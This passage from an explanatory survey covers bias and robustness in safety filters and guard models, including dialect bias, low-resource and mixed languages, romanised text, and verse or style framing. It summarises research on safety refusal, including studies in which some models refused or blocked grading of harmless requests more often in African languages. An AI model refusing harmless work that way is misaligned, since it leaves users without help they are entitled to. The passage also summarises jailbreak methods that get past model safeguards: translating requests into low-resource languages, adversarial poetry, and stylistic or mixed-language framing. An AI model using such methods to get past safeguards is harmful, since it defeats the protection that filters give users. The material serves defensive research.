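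General expertise in discrimination does not replace knowledge of the dialect. Feminist and anti-racism activists labelled one of the five tweet collections that Davidson and colleagues studied, but a classifier trained on their labels still marked Black-aligned tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones.

### Rebalanced data and debiased training

When a word misleads a classifier because it rarely appears in harmless training examples, developers can add harmless examples that contain it. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles containing the affected identity terms, enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the dataset as a whole. They did this separately for each range of lengths, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They assumed the passages were harmless instead of labelling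 each one, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were.

To test the result, they inserted identity terms into sentence patterns such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. The table shows each classifier version's average AUC over ten training runs.

| Training data | Ordinary comments | Sentences with identity terms |
|---|---|---|
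| Original comments | 0.960 | 0.952 |
| With 4,620 random passages | 0.957 | 0.946 |
| With 4,620 balancing passages | 0.959 | 0.960 |

Adding random passages made the classifier slightly worse, so the gain came from the balancing, not from having more data. The gain was small, though, and was measured on artificial sentences. A dialect is also harder to balance than a word, because it consists of many features that occur together and encyclopaedia articles contain little AAE. Developers would need harmless conversations in the dialect, labelled by people who understand them.

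A related method is meant to correct the labels automatically. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* describes a study that used GPT-3 to convert tweets from Black-aligned to white-aligned English. If the converted tweet looks harmless, the original's "offensive" label may be a reaction to the dialect. The conversion has to preserve the tweet's meaning, because a model that softens an insult while changing the dialect would make an offensive tweet look mislabelled.

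Developers can also change the training itself. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* uses adversarial training, in which one part of a model learns to detect abuse while a second part, the adversary, tries to identify the dialect from the same internal representation. In its general form, training adjusts that representation to minimise

*L*(abuse) − *λL*(dialect),

where each *L* is the error on one task and *λ* sets how strongly the training penalises traces of the dialect. If the adversary can do no better than guess, the abuse detector can't use the dialect as a shortcut.

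Making a filter's representation of text blind to dialect doesn't require corrected labels, but it can remove useful information. The filter might stop penalising the grammar of African American English (AAE), but it needs to recognise AAE to judge whether a reclaimed word is probably friendly or hostile in a given message. Measured accuracy can also fall when the filter improves, because a filter that stops repeating the annotators' mistakes will be marked wrong wherever the test labels contain them.

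Training on more of the dialect avoids that loss of information. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* credits this kind of training for fairer results from one language model, Latimer, without major new errors on standard English. However, Latimer still wrongly detected joy about 1.5 times as often in texts with few AAE features. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) still lists the suppression of legitimate dialect among the field's persistent problems.

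### Why a more lenient threshold can backfire

An operator who can't retrain a filter might instead raise its threshold for flagging messages in the dialect. Sabadin and colleagues warn that this also reduces protection for the people who speak it. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages in one dialect, 500 are harmful. Raising the threshold reduces the number of harmless messages flagged from 1,425 (15%) to 475 (5%), but it also reduces the number of harmful messages caught from 400 (80%) to 300 (60%).

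| | Usual threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 1,425 | 475 |
| Misses | 100 | 200 |

The change spares 950 harmless messages, but twice as many harmful ones get through. People often talk to others who share their dialect, so many of the victims would belong to the group the operator was trying to help.

The size of this tradeoff depends on how the bias affects the scores. In the example with groups A and B, the dialect added 0.53 to every message's *z*. Raising group A's threshold from 0.50 to about 0.63 would cancel that addition. The filter would catch somewhat less harm in group A, but it would treat both groups the same. If the filter can't distinguish a threat from a joke in the dialect, raising the threshold would flag fewer jokes only by missing more threats.

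Measuring AUC within the dialect helps tell these situations apart. In an invented example from Dixon and colleagues, one of three groups of comments gets much higher scores than the others. AUC is 0.93 within each group but only 0.79 when the groups are combined. The filter ranks messages well within each group, so separate thresholds would help. A low AUC within the dialect would mean the filter needs better training.

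Separate thresholds also require the filter to estimate the dialect of each message, and it will sometimes be wrong. Because dialect is a rough guide to race, the operator would in effect apply different rules to different racial groups. Outsiders who imitate the dialect to mock or threaten its speakers would also get the lenient threshold. Racist abuse in standard English would still face the old threshold, so the filter would keep missing the anti-Black posts it misses now.

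## Low-resource, mixed and romanised languages

A dialect of English shares most of its words with the English that a filter already covers, but the filter may cover almost nothing of a low-resource language, one with little text available for training models. *AFRIGUARD* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) lists how much text one large web collection contains in ten African languages. It has about 2,400 megabytes of Swahili, 88 of Oromo and 5 of Wolof, although Oromo has about 37 million speakers and Wolof about 5 million.

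### Why detection learned in English transfers unevenly

Labelled examples of harm are scarce in most languages, so developers rely on cross-lingual transfer. They train a multilingual model to detect harm in one or a few languages and expect it to do the same in others. This can work because such models tend to give similar embeddings to sentences with the same meaning in different languages, so a rule learned from English sentences also fits their Spanish equivalents.

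The embeddings match less closely when the model has seen little of a language. The table uses invented embeddings and the same classifier as in the "helllo" example.

| Message | Embedding | Score for "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Threat in English | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.92 |
| Same threat in Spanish | (0.85, 0.15) | 0.89 |
| Same threat in a low-resource language | (0.45, 0.50) | 0.45 |
| Greeting in English | (0.10, 0.90) | 0.08 |
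| Same greeting in the low-resource language | (0.40, 0.50) | 0.40 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the filter misses the threat in the low-resource language. A threshold of 0.42 would catch it, but the scores for the threat and the greeting are so close that a slight change of wording could turn the greeting into a false positive.

Tokenisers also tend to split words from these languages into more pieces. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) suggest that this is why their multilingual classifier did worse in Icelandic, whose words take many endings, than in Slovenian.

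The guard models Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard cover 119 and 17 languages, but Sabadin and colleagues note that the multilingual safety data behind such models relies heavily on machine translation of English examples. Machine translation can lose the harmful meaning, and it also changes the style. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, language models tend to turn slang and terse requests into polished, formal sentences, so a filter trained on the results gets few examples of how people actually write.

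Some harms rarely come up in English-language data. One scenario in Azime and colleagues' data involves swindlers who pose as aid agencies collecting money for refugees in Goma, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A filter trained on translated American examples might detect the Swahili word for "fraud" and still miss this scam.

### A study in which English was often the weakest language

Sabadin and colleagues recount that in 2023, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages raised their success rate against GPT-4's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. Newer models show a less consistent pattern. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 61 configurations of commercial chatbots, and 22 of them gave unsafe replies more often in English than in any other language.

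The researchers used MultiJail, a public set of 315 requests in ten languages, including Swahili, Javanese and Bengali. They sent every request to every configuration ten times, which produced 1.9 million replies, and had GPT-5.2 grade them. Two of the researchers checked 300 replies. One agreed with GPT-5.2's safe-or-unsafe verdict on 93% of them, and the other on 97%.

Each configuration is a model with particular settings for output randomness, so the 61 configurations represent only 16 models. English was the weakest language for 22 configurations, including all 16 for xAI's Grok, all four for DeepSeek's model and two of the five for Anthropic's Claude. When the researchers repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, English was the weakest language for 6 of the 16 models.

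Grok accounted for much of the result. Across its configurations, 22.0% of replies in English were unsafe, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. DeepSeek's model gave unsafe replies only about 3% of the time overall, so its differences between languages were small. OpenAI's GPT models often followed the older pattern, doing worst in Swahili or Javanese.

Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it hadn't understood the question. To check, Zhang and colleagues used another model to look for replies that showed a failure to understand the language, and it found them in 2.2% of cases. Excluding them changed each language's rate by less than one percentage point. The check would catch a reply unrelated to the request but might miss one based on a subtler misreading.

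The researchers then tested 53 of the configurations on a second dataset, XSafety, and again found 22 that did worst in English. This time the 22 included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight GPT configurations, whereas no GPT configuration had done worst in English on MultiJail. Which models do worst in English therefore depends partly on the requests. Zhang and colleagues do not identify the mechanism, though they suggest that developers may have balanced helpfulness and safety differently.

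The study measured replies from chatbots, mostly small or fast versions of each company's models, and did not test separate filters. But it shows that a developer can't predict a system's weakest language just from how much text exists in each language.

### Separating the language from the request

A higher rate of unsafe replies in Swahili could have several causes. The model may be less careful in Swahili, Swahili may be hard for all models, or a few requests may have changed in translation. Zhang and colleagues separated these with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to estimate students' abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. In their version, each model is a student, each request is a question, and a safe reply is a correct answer:

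*P*(safe) = σ(*α*[(*θ* + *δ*) − (*β* + *γ* + *τ*)])

Here σ is the function that Bielik Guard uses to turn its sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1.

| Symbol | What it measures | Differs by | Invented value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *θ* | How safe the model is in general | model | 1.5 |
| *δ* | How much safer it is in this language than in English | model and language | −0.3 |
| *β* | How hard the request is to handle safely in English | request | 0.5 |
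| *γ* | How much harder this language is for all models | language | 0.2 |
| *τ* | How much harder this request is in this language | request and language | 1.0 |
| *α* | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones | request | 2 |

In English, *δ*, *γ* and *τ* are zero by definition. With the invented values, the sum is 2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 2, which gives an 88% chance of a safe reply. In the other language, *δ* and *γ* alone would reduce the chance to 73%, because 2 × (1.2 − 0.7) = 1. Adding *τ* changes the sum to 2 × (1.2 − 1.7) = −1, which reduces the chance to 27%. A plain count of unsafe replies would show the fall from 88% to 27% but not that most of it came from this one request.

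The method can separate the causes because each produces a different pattern in the data. If all models do worse on all requests in Swahili, the estimate of *γ* rises. If only one model does worse in Swahili, its *δ* falls. If all models do worse on a single request, that request's *τ* rises.

The estimates are still ambiguous, because adding 0.5 to *γ* and subtracting 0.5 from every *τ* in the same language leaves all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages and held their *τ* close to zero. Their estimation method also keeps the other *τ* values near zero unless there is strong evidence that they differ from it.

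With each language's general effect accounted for, 44% of the remaining requests were harder to handle safely in Javanese than in English. The share was 34% in Swahili and 17–27% in the other seven languages. Safety weaknesses on particular requests were therefore more common in Javanese and Swahili, even though English had the highest overall rate of unsafe replies.

Including *τ* also improved predictions of a random fifth of the results that the researchers had hidden, raising the AUC from 0.89 to 0.94. For a family of models not used to fit the formula, however, a simple table of past averages for each request and language did slightly better than the full formula (0.86, compared with 0.83). The list of problem requests is also less stable than the ranking of models. When the researchers replaced English with another reference language, only about 55 of the 100 highest values of *τ* typically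 stayed on the list.

The formula doesn't represent mistranslation separately, so its effect is included in *τ*. To help estimate this effect, native speakers rated all 945 requests in Chinese, Thai and Bengali. They found serious errors in 40 and noticeable problems in another 66. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in *τ* overall, but it mattered a great deal in a few extreme cases. The request with the highest *τ* in several languages was about stealing a car, but the Bengali version was about warming one up. Some of the "unsafe" replies to the Bengali version may therefore have been answers to a harmless question.

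Culture may explain some of the rest. Native speakers looked at 30 requests that had an extreme *τ* despite a perfect translation, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One request mentioned US Social Security numbers, which have no direct equivalent in some countries. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues treat culture only as a plausible factor.

### Guard models in ten African languages

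Azime and colleagues tested guard models directly, using a dataset they built called AfriGuard. The chatbot Grok 3 wrote scenarios in English about particular African countries, then two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Google's software translated these into Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba or isiZulu. Native speakers corrected the translations, and three of them labelled each request. AfriGuard has about 1,000 test requests per language.

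Nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1 or less (out of 100) in the African languages. Guessing would score about 50, because half of the requests were harmful. Llama Guard and WildGuard erred mainly by missing harmful requests, while the other guard models erred mainly by flagging harmless ones. An operator who switched from one of the first two to another model could therefore miss fewer harmful requests but block more harmless ones, without any change in the overall score.

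General-purpose models did much better. The best open one, AfriqueQwen3.5 with 9 billion parameters, reached an average F1 of 90.6. It had further training on African languages, while the guard models were specialised for safety. This suggests that the guard models' main weakness was understanding the languages.

Sorting requests into ten types of harm was hard for every model. The strongest averaged an F1 of about 55 in the African languages, and no guard model exceeded 33. Scores were lowest for "ethical and moral risk", which covers deception that may be legal, and "systemic risk", which covers threats to infrastructure or society. Language explains only part of the difficulty, since one of the strongest models scored only 58 in English and 55 in the African languages. Guard models were also at a disadvantage because they had been trained on different lists of categories.

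While choosing a model to grade replies, the researchers noticed that some recent models blocked the grading or failed to complete it. Claude Fable 5 gave no verdict for 10.8% of harmless requests in African languages and 3.4% in English. Gemini 3.8 Flash graded all the harmless requests but failed on 36% of the harmful ones in African languages and 5% in English. These failures could be refusals or blocks by a separate filter. Either way, a system can become stricter in a less familiar language and may block harmless text as a result.

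### Replies that are safe only because they are incoherent

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful requests in Wolof. It refuses 40, gives harmful help with 30 and answers the other 30 with garbled text. A test that counts every reply without harmful help as safe would give the chatbot a score of 70%, although it refused only 40 requests. If its Wolof improved but its safety training didn't, it might also help with the 30 requests that had received garbled replies, which would lower its score to 40%.

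Azime and colleagues call such garbled replies "incidental non-assistance" and often found them in African languages. They had GPT-5.6 Sol rate how each reply handled the risk and, separately, how good its language was. Replies that were harmless only because they made no sense got no credit for safety.

| Model | Risk handling, African languages | Risk handling, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
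|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The best model's risk-handling score fell by only about two points out of 100 outside English, so the gap isn't inevitable. Human reviewers agreed with at least 87% of the judge's labels, but they checked only Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba. The judge may be less reliable in Wolof or Twi, which have far less text.

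Programs that count chatbots' refusals also have difficulty with low-resource languages. An existing multilingual refusal detector scored below 70 on AfriGuard's replies, while one that Azime and colleagues trained on African languages scored above 90. A low refusal rate in Hausa may therefore mean that the detector missed refusals.

### Translating the input first

An operator with a good English filter can translate every message into English and filter the translation. The operator then needs no harmful examples in other languages and maintains only one filter, but must run a translation model on every message.

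None of these studies directly tested translating requests into English, but AfriGuard gives a rough idea of how much it could help. Azime and colleagues ran each model on the African-language requests and on the English originals, which are what a perfect translator would produce. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored about 15 points higher on the originals, so translation could help it a good deal. A smaller version of AfriqueQwen3.5 did slightly better in the African languages, so translation would probably make it worse.

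Real translators make mistakes that can affect the filter's decision. If a translator turns a harmful question into one about warming up a car, the English filter has no reason to flag it. A translator could also render a harmless idiom about "killing time" too literally, causing the filter to flag it. Mistakes are likely to be most common in low-resource languages, where the operator needs translation most. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that, during preparation of its training data, over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output consisted of repetitive loops.

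Language models may also refuse to translate harmful text. HaloGuard's translators typically refused 5–20% of the harmful examples in each language, and more in low-resource languages. In one case, the program stored a Swahili refusal as the translation. A filter that received this refusal instead of the user's message would probably let it through, so an operator needs to detect failed translations and decide what to do with them.

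### CREST: 13 training languages to serve 100

Bansal and Mishra tried to improve transfer by choosing the training languages carefully. They started with XLM-R, a model trained on text in 100 languages. They translated MultiJail into all 100, averaged XLM-R's embeddings for each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups with similar averages. They then chose one or two languages with plenty of text from each group, 13 in all, and translated about 30,000 English safety examples into them. The larger version of the resulting classifier, CREST, has about 560 million parameters.

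The larger CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 low-resource languages that were not in its safety training. Icelandic had the lowest score (82.6) and Javanese the highest (86.3) among those languages.

Separate experiments suggest that the grouping matters, though sometimes only slightly. Bansal and Mishra trained classifiers on Hindi, Chinese or both, and tested them on six languages from each group.

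| Training language | F1, Indic languages | F1, East and Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 86.3 | 85.1 |
| Chinese | 82.7 | 85.8 |
| Both | 87.6 | 87.4 |

A classifier trained on Hindi also did nearly as well in Assamese as one trained on Assamese (83.9, compared with 84.7), and slightly better in Sindhi than one trained on Sindhi. Training on a related language may therefore work nearly as well as training on the target language. But the training data and all these tests were machine-translated, so a classifier could do well by adapting to translated prose.

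F1 can also hide false positives. HarmBench, one of the six tests behind the averages, consists of harmful requests, so flagging too much doesn't lower a filter's score on it. The smaller CREST scored 91.5 on HarmBench in Javanese and 80.9 in English. On another test, which includes harmless texts, it scored lower in Javanese (80.2) than in English (84.2). A classifier that was slightly more likely to flag a text because it was in Javanese would produce this pattern.

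CREST did much worse on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a test that its developers describe as naturally collected. The larger version scored 56.8 and the smaller one 69.4. DuoGuard, a competing filter that did poorly on most other tests, scored 76.6. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that this shows the limits of relying on translated data.

### HaloGuard: harmless examples in every language

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports that a guard trained only on English missed far more harmful prompts once they were translated. The developers first tried to fix this by translating only the harmful half of their training data. The new version then flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. Every Chinese text in its training data was harmful, so it had learned to treat Chinese characters as a sign of harm. Classifiers make a less extreme form of the same mistake with dialect.

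To address this, the developers translated pairs of prompts, one harmful and one harmless on the same topic, into 46 languages. When both prompts in a pair are in Chinese, the filter can't use the script to predict the label. The developers also had to limit the number of translations, because in an early build without limits, harmless translations made up about 66% of the data and the filter caught less harmful text in English.

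The paper describes the final balance in each language as roughly one harmful example to one harmless one, but its breakdown shows that about 45% of the English examples are harmful, compared with 25% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A classifier that learned this difference could score Chinese text too low, the opposite of the original error.

The translations were hardest to check in the languages where checking was most needed. A second language model compared each translation of a harmful request with the original, to reject any that softened the request. In a trial with Amharic, it rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The developers therefore turned this check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, leaving simpler checks for refusals and repetitive output.

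*CultureGuard* (2025) describes a check that doesn't require a model to understand the target language. Software translates each example into the target language and back into English, and an English guard model labels both the original and the back-translation. The example stays in the dataset only if the labels match. This catches translations that permanently lose the harmful meaning, but not awkward ones that still translate back into correct English.

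HaloGuard's smaller model has an average F1 of 90.9 on seven benchmarks, higher than guard models more than 30 times its size. The developers evaluated it mainly in English, so this score is little evidence of how well the balanced training worked in the 46 other languages.

### Data from native speakers

Native speakers can supply what translation leaves out, such as slang, local frauds and insults with no English equivalent. They can write examples, correct translations or label what others have written. AfriGuard used them for correcting and labelling, partly to limit how much harmful material they had to read.

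Review by native speakers made the most difference for Wolof, where it kept out some machine-written scenarios that local people found unrealistic. The reviewers found nearly all the scenarios for the other nine languages plausible, but only 85% of the ratings for the Wolof scenarios, which were set in Senegal, were favourable.

Training on the reviewed data, along with a larger English set about African countries, helped some models considerably. After Azime and colleagues trained Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual chatbot, on requests paired with suitable replies, its F1 score for telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages rose from 75.5 to 86.8. The test scenarios were new, but Grok 3 wrote them too, so the gain may be smaller on requests from real users.

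The clearest result on real traffic comes from Polish, which has far more text than any of AfriGuard's languages. Bielik Guard, trained on Polish volunteers' ratings, had far higher precision than the multilingual guard models its developers compared it with. Its Polish base model probably helped too, but the size of the gap suggests that local data can matter more than the number of languages a model supports.

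Collecting such data takes time and money. AfriGuard needed 30 annotators and 10 coordinators for ten languages. Transfer from a related language could provide basic coverage at lower cost, and native speakers could concentrate on test data and on harms that translation misses.

### Code-switching

People who speak several languages often mix them in one message, which linguists call code-switching. In "See you a las once", the last three words are Spanish for "at eleven", but "once" is also an English word. A filter has to identify the language of each word from the words around it. Mixing also makes it harder to translate the message first, because a program that assigns one language to the whole message may leave part of it untranslated.

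Training sets made by translating whole prompts contain little text that mixes languages, so a filter can do well in each of two languages without having been trained on text that combines them. Sabadin and colleagues cite research from 2024 in which chatbots gave unsafe replies to mixed-language requests more often than to English ones. Bansal and Mishra ran several filters on CSRT, the dataset from that research. The table compares each filter's score on CSRT with its average F1 on six English tests.

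| Filter | English tests | Mixed languages (CSRT) |
|---|---|---|
| CREST, smaller | 83.8 | 93.2 |
| CREST, larger | 86.4 | 92.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 88.9 | 90.6 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol | 87.3 | 85.4 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 85.8 | 76.9 |
| DuoGuard | 73.2 | 53.1 |

Scores fell most for Llama Guard 3 and DuoGuard. CREST and the larger PolyGuard model scored higher on mixed text than on English, though not necessarily because they interpreted it better. CSRT is a collection of requests designed to provoke harmful replies, so a filter that flagged all mixed text would score very well on it. A fair test would also include harmless mixed messages, such as chat between bilingual friends.

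Training on mixed-language examples can help a classifier. After Wang and colleagues retrained their BERT classifier on such examples, it missed far fewer abusive messages with toxic words in another language. But the added examples were all abusive, so the classifier may have learned to treat foreign words as a warning sign, much as HaloGuard's early version treated Chinese characters.

### Romanised text

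Many people type Hindi, Arabic and other languages in Latin letters, often because that is quicker on their keyboard. This romanised text can be in a single language. For example, "Hum log ghar ja rahe hain" ("We are going home") is entirely Hindi. A model trained on Hindi in Devanagari, its usual script, may not connect these words with their Devanagari forms, since the two share no characters. It may also treat "hum" and "log" as the English words.

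Romanised Hindi has no standard spelling, which adds to the problem. The word for "not" can appear as "nahi", "nahin" or "nhi", and a tokeniser may split each version differently. A spelling corrector built for English would treat all three as mistakes. Normalisation can also change a word's meaning. Some Arabic speakers use "7" for a sound that Latin letters lack, as in "mar7aba" ("hello"). A program that treats "7" as a disguised "t" would produce "martaba" ("rank").

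Support for a language doesn't guarantee support for its romanised form. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists Hindi among its 46 languages, but its developers instructed their translation model to write Hindi only in Devanagari. Sabadin and colleagues did include romanised Hindi in their tests of guard models.

An operator could convert romanised messages back to their usual script before filtering, so that the filter could apply its training in that script. The converter would have to recognise romanised text and handle its many spellings, and it could garble English words in a mixed message. Alternatively, developers could use a program to convert existing Hindi training data into Latin letters. This would take little work, but the program would have to vary its spelling as people do, and developers would have to convert harmless examples as well as harmful ones.

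## Verse, metaphor and fictional framing

A message in standard English, with no misspellings or code words, can still take an unusual form such as a poem, an extended metaphor or a story. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025) found that 25 language models refused harmful requests far less often when the requests were in verse. The study measured the models' own refusals, so it doesn't show how separate filters respond to verse. In DW's *AI language models duped by poems* (2025), Federico Pierucci, one of the researchers, said they didn't yet know why verse had this effect.

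### What attention patterns reveal about verse

A model might fail to refuse a harmful request in verse because it doesn't recognise the text as a poem, or because it recognises the form but doesn't apply its safety training to it. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) examined the internals of Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-14B to find out which. They sent it 1,197 harmful requests in prose and 1,200 in verse. Three other models graded the replies, and people checked the grades. The model gave unsafe replies to 10.4% of the prose requests and 46.9% of the verse requests.

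The researchers then examined the model's attention. As a language model generates each token, it gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much that token influences the next step. Qwen3-14B calculates 1,600 sets of these weights for each new token. They condensed the weights from the first 50 tokens of each reply into 72 numbers. Each number covers one part of the reply (early, middle or late), one of four groups of layers, and one of six kinds of token in the request, such as punctuation or figurative language.

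Finally, they trained several probes on these numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from a model's internal activity. The main probes use a weighted sum, as the last layer of Bielik Guard does.

| What the probe had to predict | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the request was verse or prose | 98.5% | 0.997 |
| Whether the reply was unsafe, prose requests | 67.3% | 0.709 |
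| Whether the reply was unsafe, verse requests | 65.8% | 0.722 |

Guessing would be right about half the time. More complex classifiers did no better at predicting unsafe replies, so the simple probes probably hadn't missed a complicated pattern. The numbers that identified verse were also largely different from those that predicted an unsafe reply. Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that the model detects the verse form, but largely separately from how it detects harm. That would be a case of mismatched generalisation, since the model can interpret the poem well enough to answer it.

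The result is weaker evidence about whether the model detects harm than about whether it detects poetic form. Every request in the test was harmful, so the second and third probes predicted what the model would do, not whether it had detected the harm. The model may have detected the harm in a poem and answered anyway. Adding harmless poems to the test would help settle this.

The verse requests were also 3.3 times as long as the prose ones on average. The researchers averaged the weights over the tokens of each kind to limit the effect of length. But each set of attention weights adds up to 1, so a token in a longer request tends to get a smaller weight. The first probe may therefore have partly detected length.

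The researchers studied only one model, with its reasoning mode switched off, so it answered without first working through the request. They also looked only at attention, and harm may leave a clearer trace in the other calculations within each layer.

In a separate test on 60 requests, the researchers added or removed one poetic feature at a time. A single change altered the outcome in about 16% of cases, and no one feature was decisive. They attribute the effect of verse to unusual features accumulating and to the absence of explicit words that the model had learned to refuse. They also cite follow-up research that found a slightly stronger effect with folktales, which suggests that verse isn't essential.

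### How harmless examples can make a style seem safe

In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) suggest how a model could come to associate a style with harmlessness. Chatbots learn to follow instructions from thousands of examples, most of them harmless. If nearly every example that asks for a poem gets a helpful answer, the model can learn to help with requests for poems whatever their subject. The researchers call this superficial style alignment. Classifiers make the reverse mistake with dialect, treating a style as a sign of harm.

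Suppose a model's chance of refusing depends on a sum *z*, converted to a probability with the same formula as Bielik Guard's scores. A harmful request in ordinary prose has *z* = 2, which gives an 88% chance of refusal. After further training on harmless poems, asking for a poem lowers *z* by 3, to −1, and the chance falls to 27%. If adding a few examples of refusals of harmful poem requests meant that asking for a poem lowered *z* by only 0.5, to 1.5, the chance would rise to 82%.

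Xiao and colleagues first tested 36 models on 2,134 harmful requests from seven public test sets. They shortened each request to its subject, as if cutting "Create a list of healthy snacks" to "healthy snacks". Thirty-two models complied more often with the full requests. The increase tended to be larger in models that gave more attention to the style words, such as "Create a list of", than to the subject (rank correlation 0.456). Some of the difference may instead arise because a fragment such as "healthy snacks" contains no instruction.

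The second experiment tested the effect of training more directly by further training the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on 1,000 harmless instructions. The researchers prepared several versions of the instructions, including some that asked for lists and some that asked for poems. Training on any version made the model comply more often with harmful requests, and the increase was largest when the requests asked for the style used in training. Mixing in instructions without style words largely prevented this. Whether the style words came at the beginning or the end made little difference.

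To fix the problem, Xiao and colleagues mixed 50 examples of safe replies to harmful requests, written in the same style, into 10,000 harmless styled instructions. The table shows the percentage-point change in harmful compliance in that style after training.

| Model and style | No safety examples | Safety examples in varied styles | 50 safety examples in the same style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, poems | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
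| Llama 3.1 8B, poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, poems | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, legal documents | +70.5 | +44.5 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B, legal documents | +43.7 | +5.8 | −4.7 |

Adding safety examples reduced quality only slightly. Training on poems alone raised the rate at which a judge preferred Llama's answers to reference answers by 16.8 points, compared with 16.6 when safety examples were included. For Gemma, the gain fell from 10.9 points to 8.9. Another method, which limited how much training could change the first words of a reply, also kept the increase in harmful compliance on poems below one point, but the models learned the style less well.

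Xiao and colleagues used ordinary prose to ask for a poem, whereas Bisconti and colleagues wrote the requests themselves in verse. The same kind of association could explain both results, but the training experiments tested that explanation only for the first. The repaired models answered ordinary requests for poems well, but this doesn't show whether they would refuse to write a harmless poem on a dark subject.

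A filter developer would need to add both harmful and harmless training examples in each style. If every poem in the training data were harmful, the filter could learn to flag verse, just as an early version of HaloGuard learned to flag Chinese. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a guard model for Russian and English whose developers applied this principle to another kind of unusual text, disguising the wording of both harmful and harmless training examples.

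### Guard models on pirate talk and legal language

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) tested six guard models on chatbot replies and reworded versions of them. One guard model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a 0.98 probability of being safe, but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41. Both sentences are refusals, so the word "unsafe" may have caused the lower score.

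Ordinary rewording rarely changed a guard model's verdict on a reply it had rated safe with a probability of at least 0.75. Every model flagged reworded versions of fewer than 1% of these replies. The results were much worse for versions in Shakespearean English, legal language, melodrama and pirate talk.

The researchers then trained the guard models to score all versions of a reply alike, by moving the scores for each set of versions towards a shared target. If the scores were 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.90, a plain average would set the target at 0.41, because the one unusually "safe" score raises it. Their method detects this kind of imbalance and chooses a target closer to the other three scores, about 0.24 in this example.

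The table shows the share of replies for which at least one of the unfamiliar styles reversed a confident verdict, before and after this training.

| Guard model | "Safe" became "unsafe" | "Unsafe" became "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 6.5% → 10.0% | 58.3% → 37.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion | 13.3% → 17.0% | 84.9% → 27.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8 billion | 18.9% → 26.9% | 20.0% → 16.7% |
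| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2 billion | 49.4% → 30.3% | 27.3% → 16.7% |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 9.7% → 4.0% | 42.3% → 18.2% |
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion | 11.5% → 10.2% | 54.6% → 25.0% |

Before training, style caused both kinds of error. The smaller Granite Guardian flagged at least one styled version of nearly half the replies it had confidently judged safe. Training made "unsafe" verdicts more stable in all six models, but made "safe" verdicts less stable in three. Some of the "unsafe" percentages may be based on very few replies, since 16.7% could be one reply in six.

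These figures count a reply if any version of it changes the verdict, so they overstate the effect of a single rewording. Some rewordings also changed the meaning. One pair was "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" and "They should go back to their own country". The second is a familiar insult to immigrants, so a guard model could be right to score it differently.

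### Depicting and instructing

Fiction can be hard to judge even for a filter that understands every word. A novel can describe a murder without helping anyone commit one, but a procedure is just as useful when a character explains it. Readers could bake bread from a full recipe in a novel, and they could follow dangerous instructions in the same way.

A filter needs to account for how much a reader could do with the text, as well as what it depicts. This is harder with a request, because the story doesn't exist yet. "Write a scene in which a baker teaches her apprentice" might produce a conversation about their lives or a usable recipe, and checking the reply would show which one it produced.

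Some developers write this distinction into their policies. The example policy in *HaloGuard 1.0* lists fictional violence, thrillers and historical battle scenes as harmless. *BingoGuard* (2025) uses levels of severity instead of a single line between safe and unsafe. It ranks fictional violence as less severe than direct instructions for hurting particular people, as long as the fiction is not extremely graphic and does not approve of the violence. An operator can then set different limits for a children's game and a writing tool.

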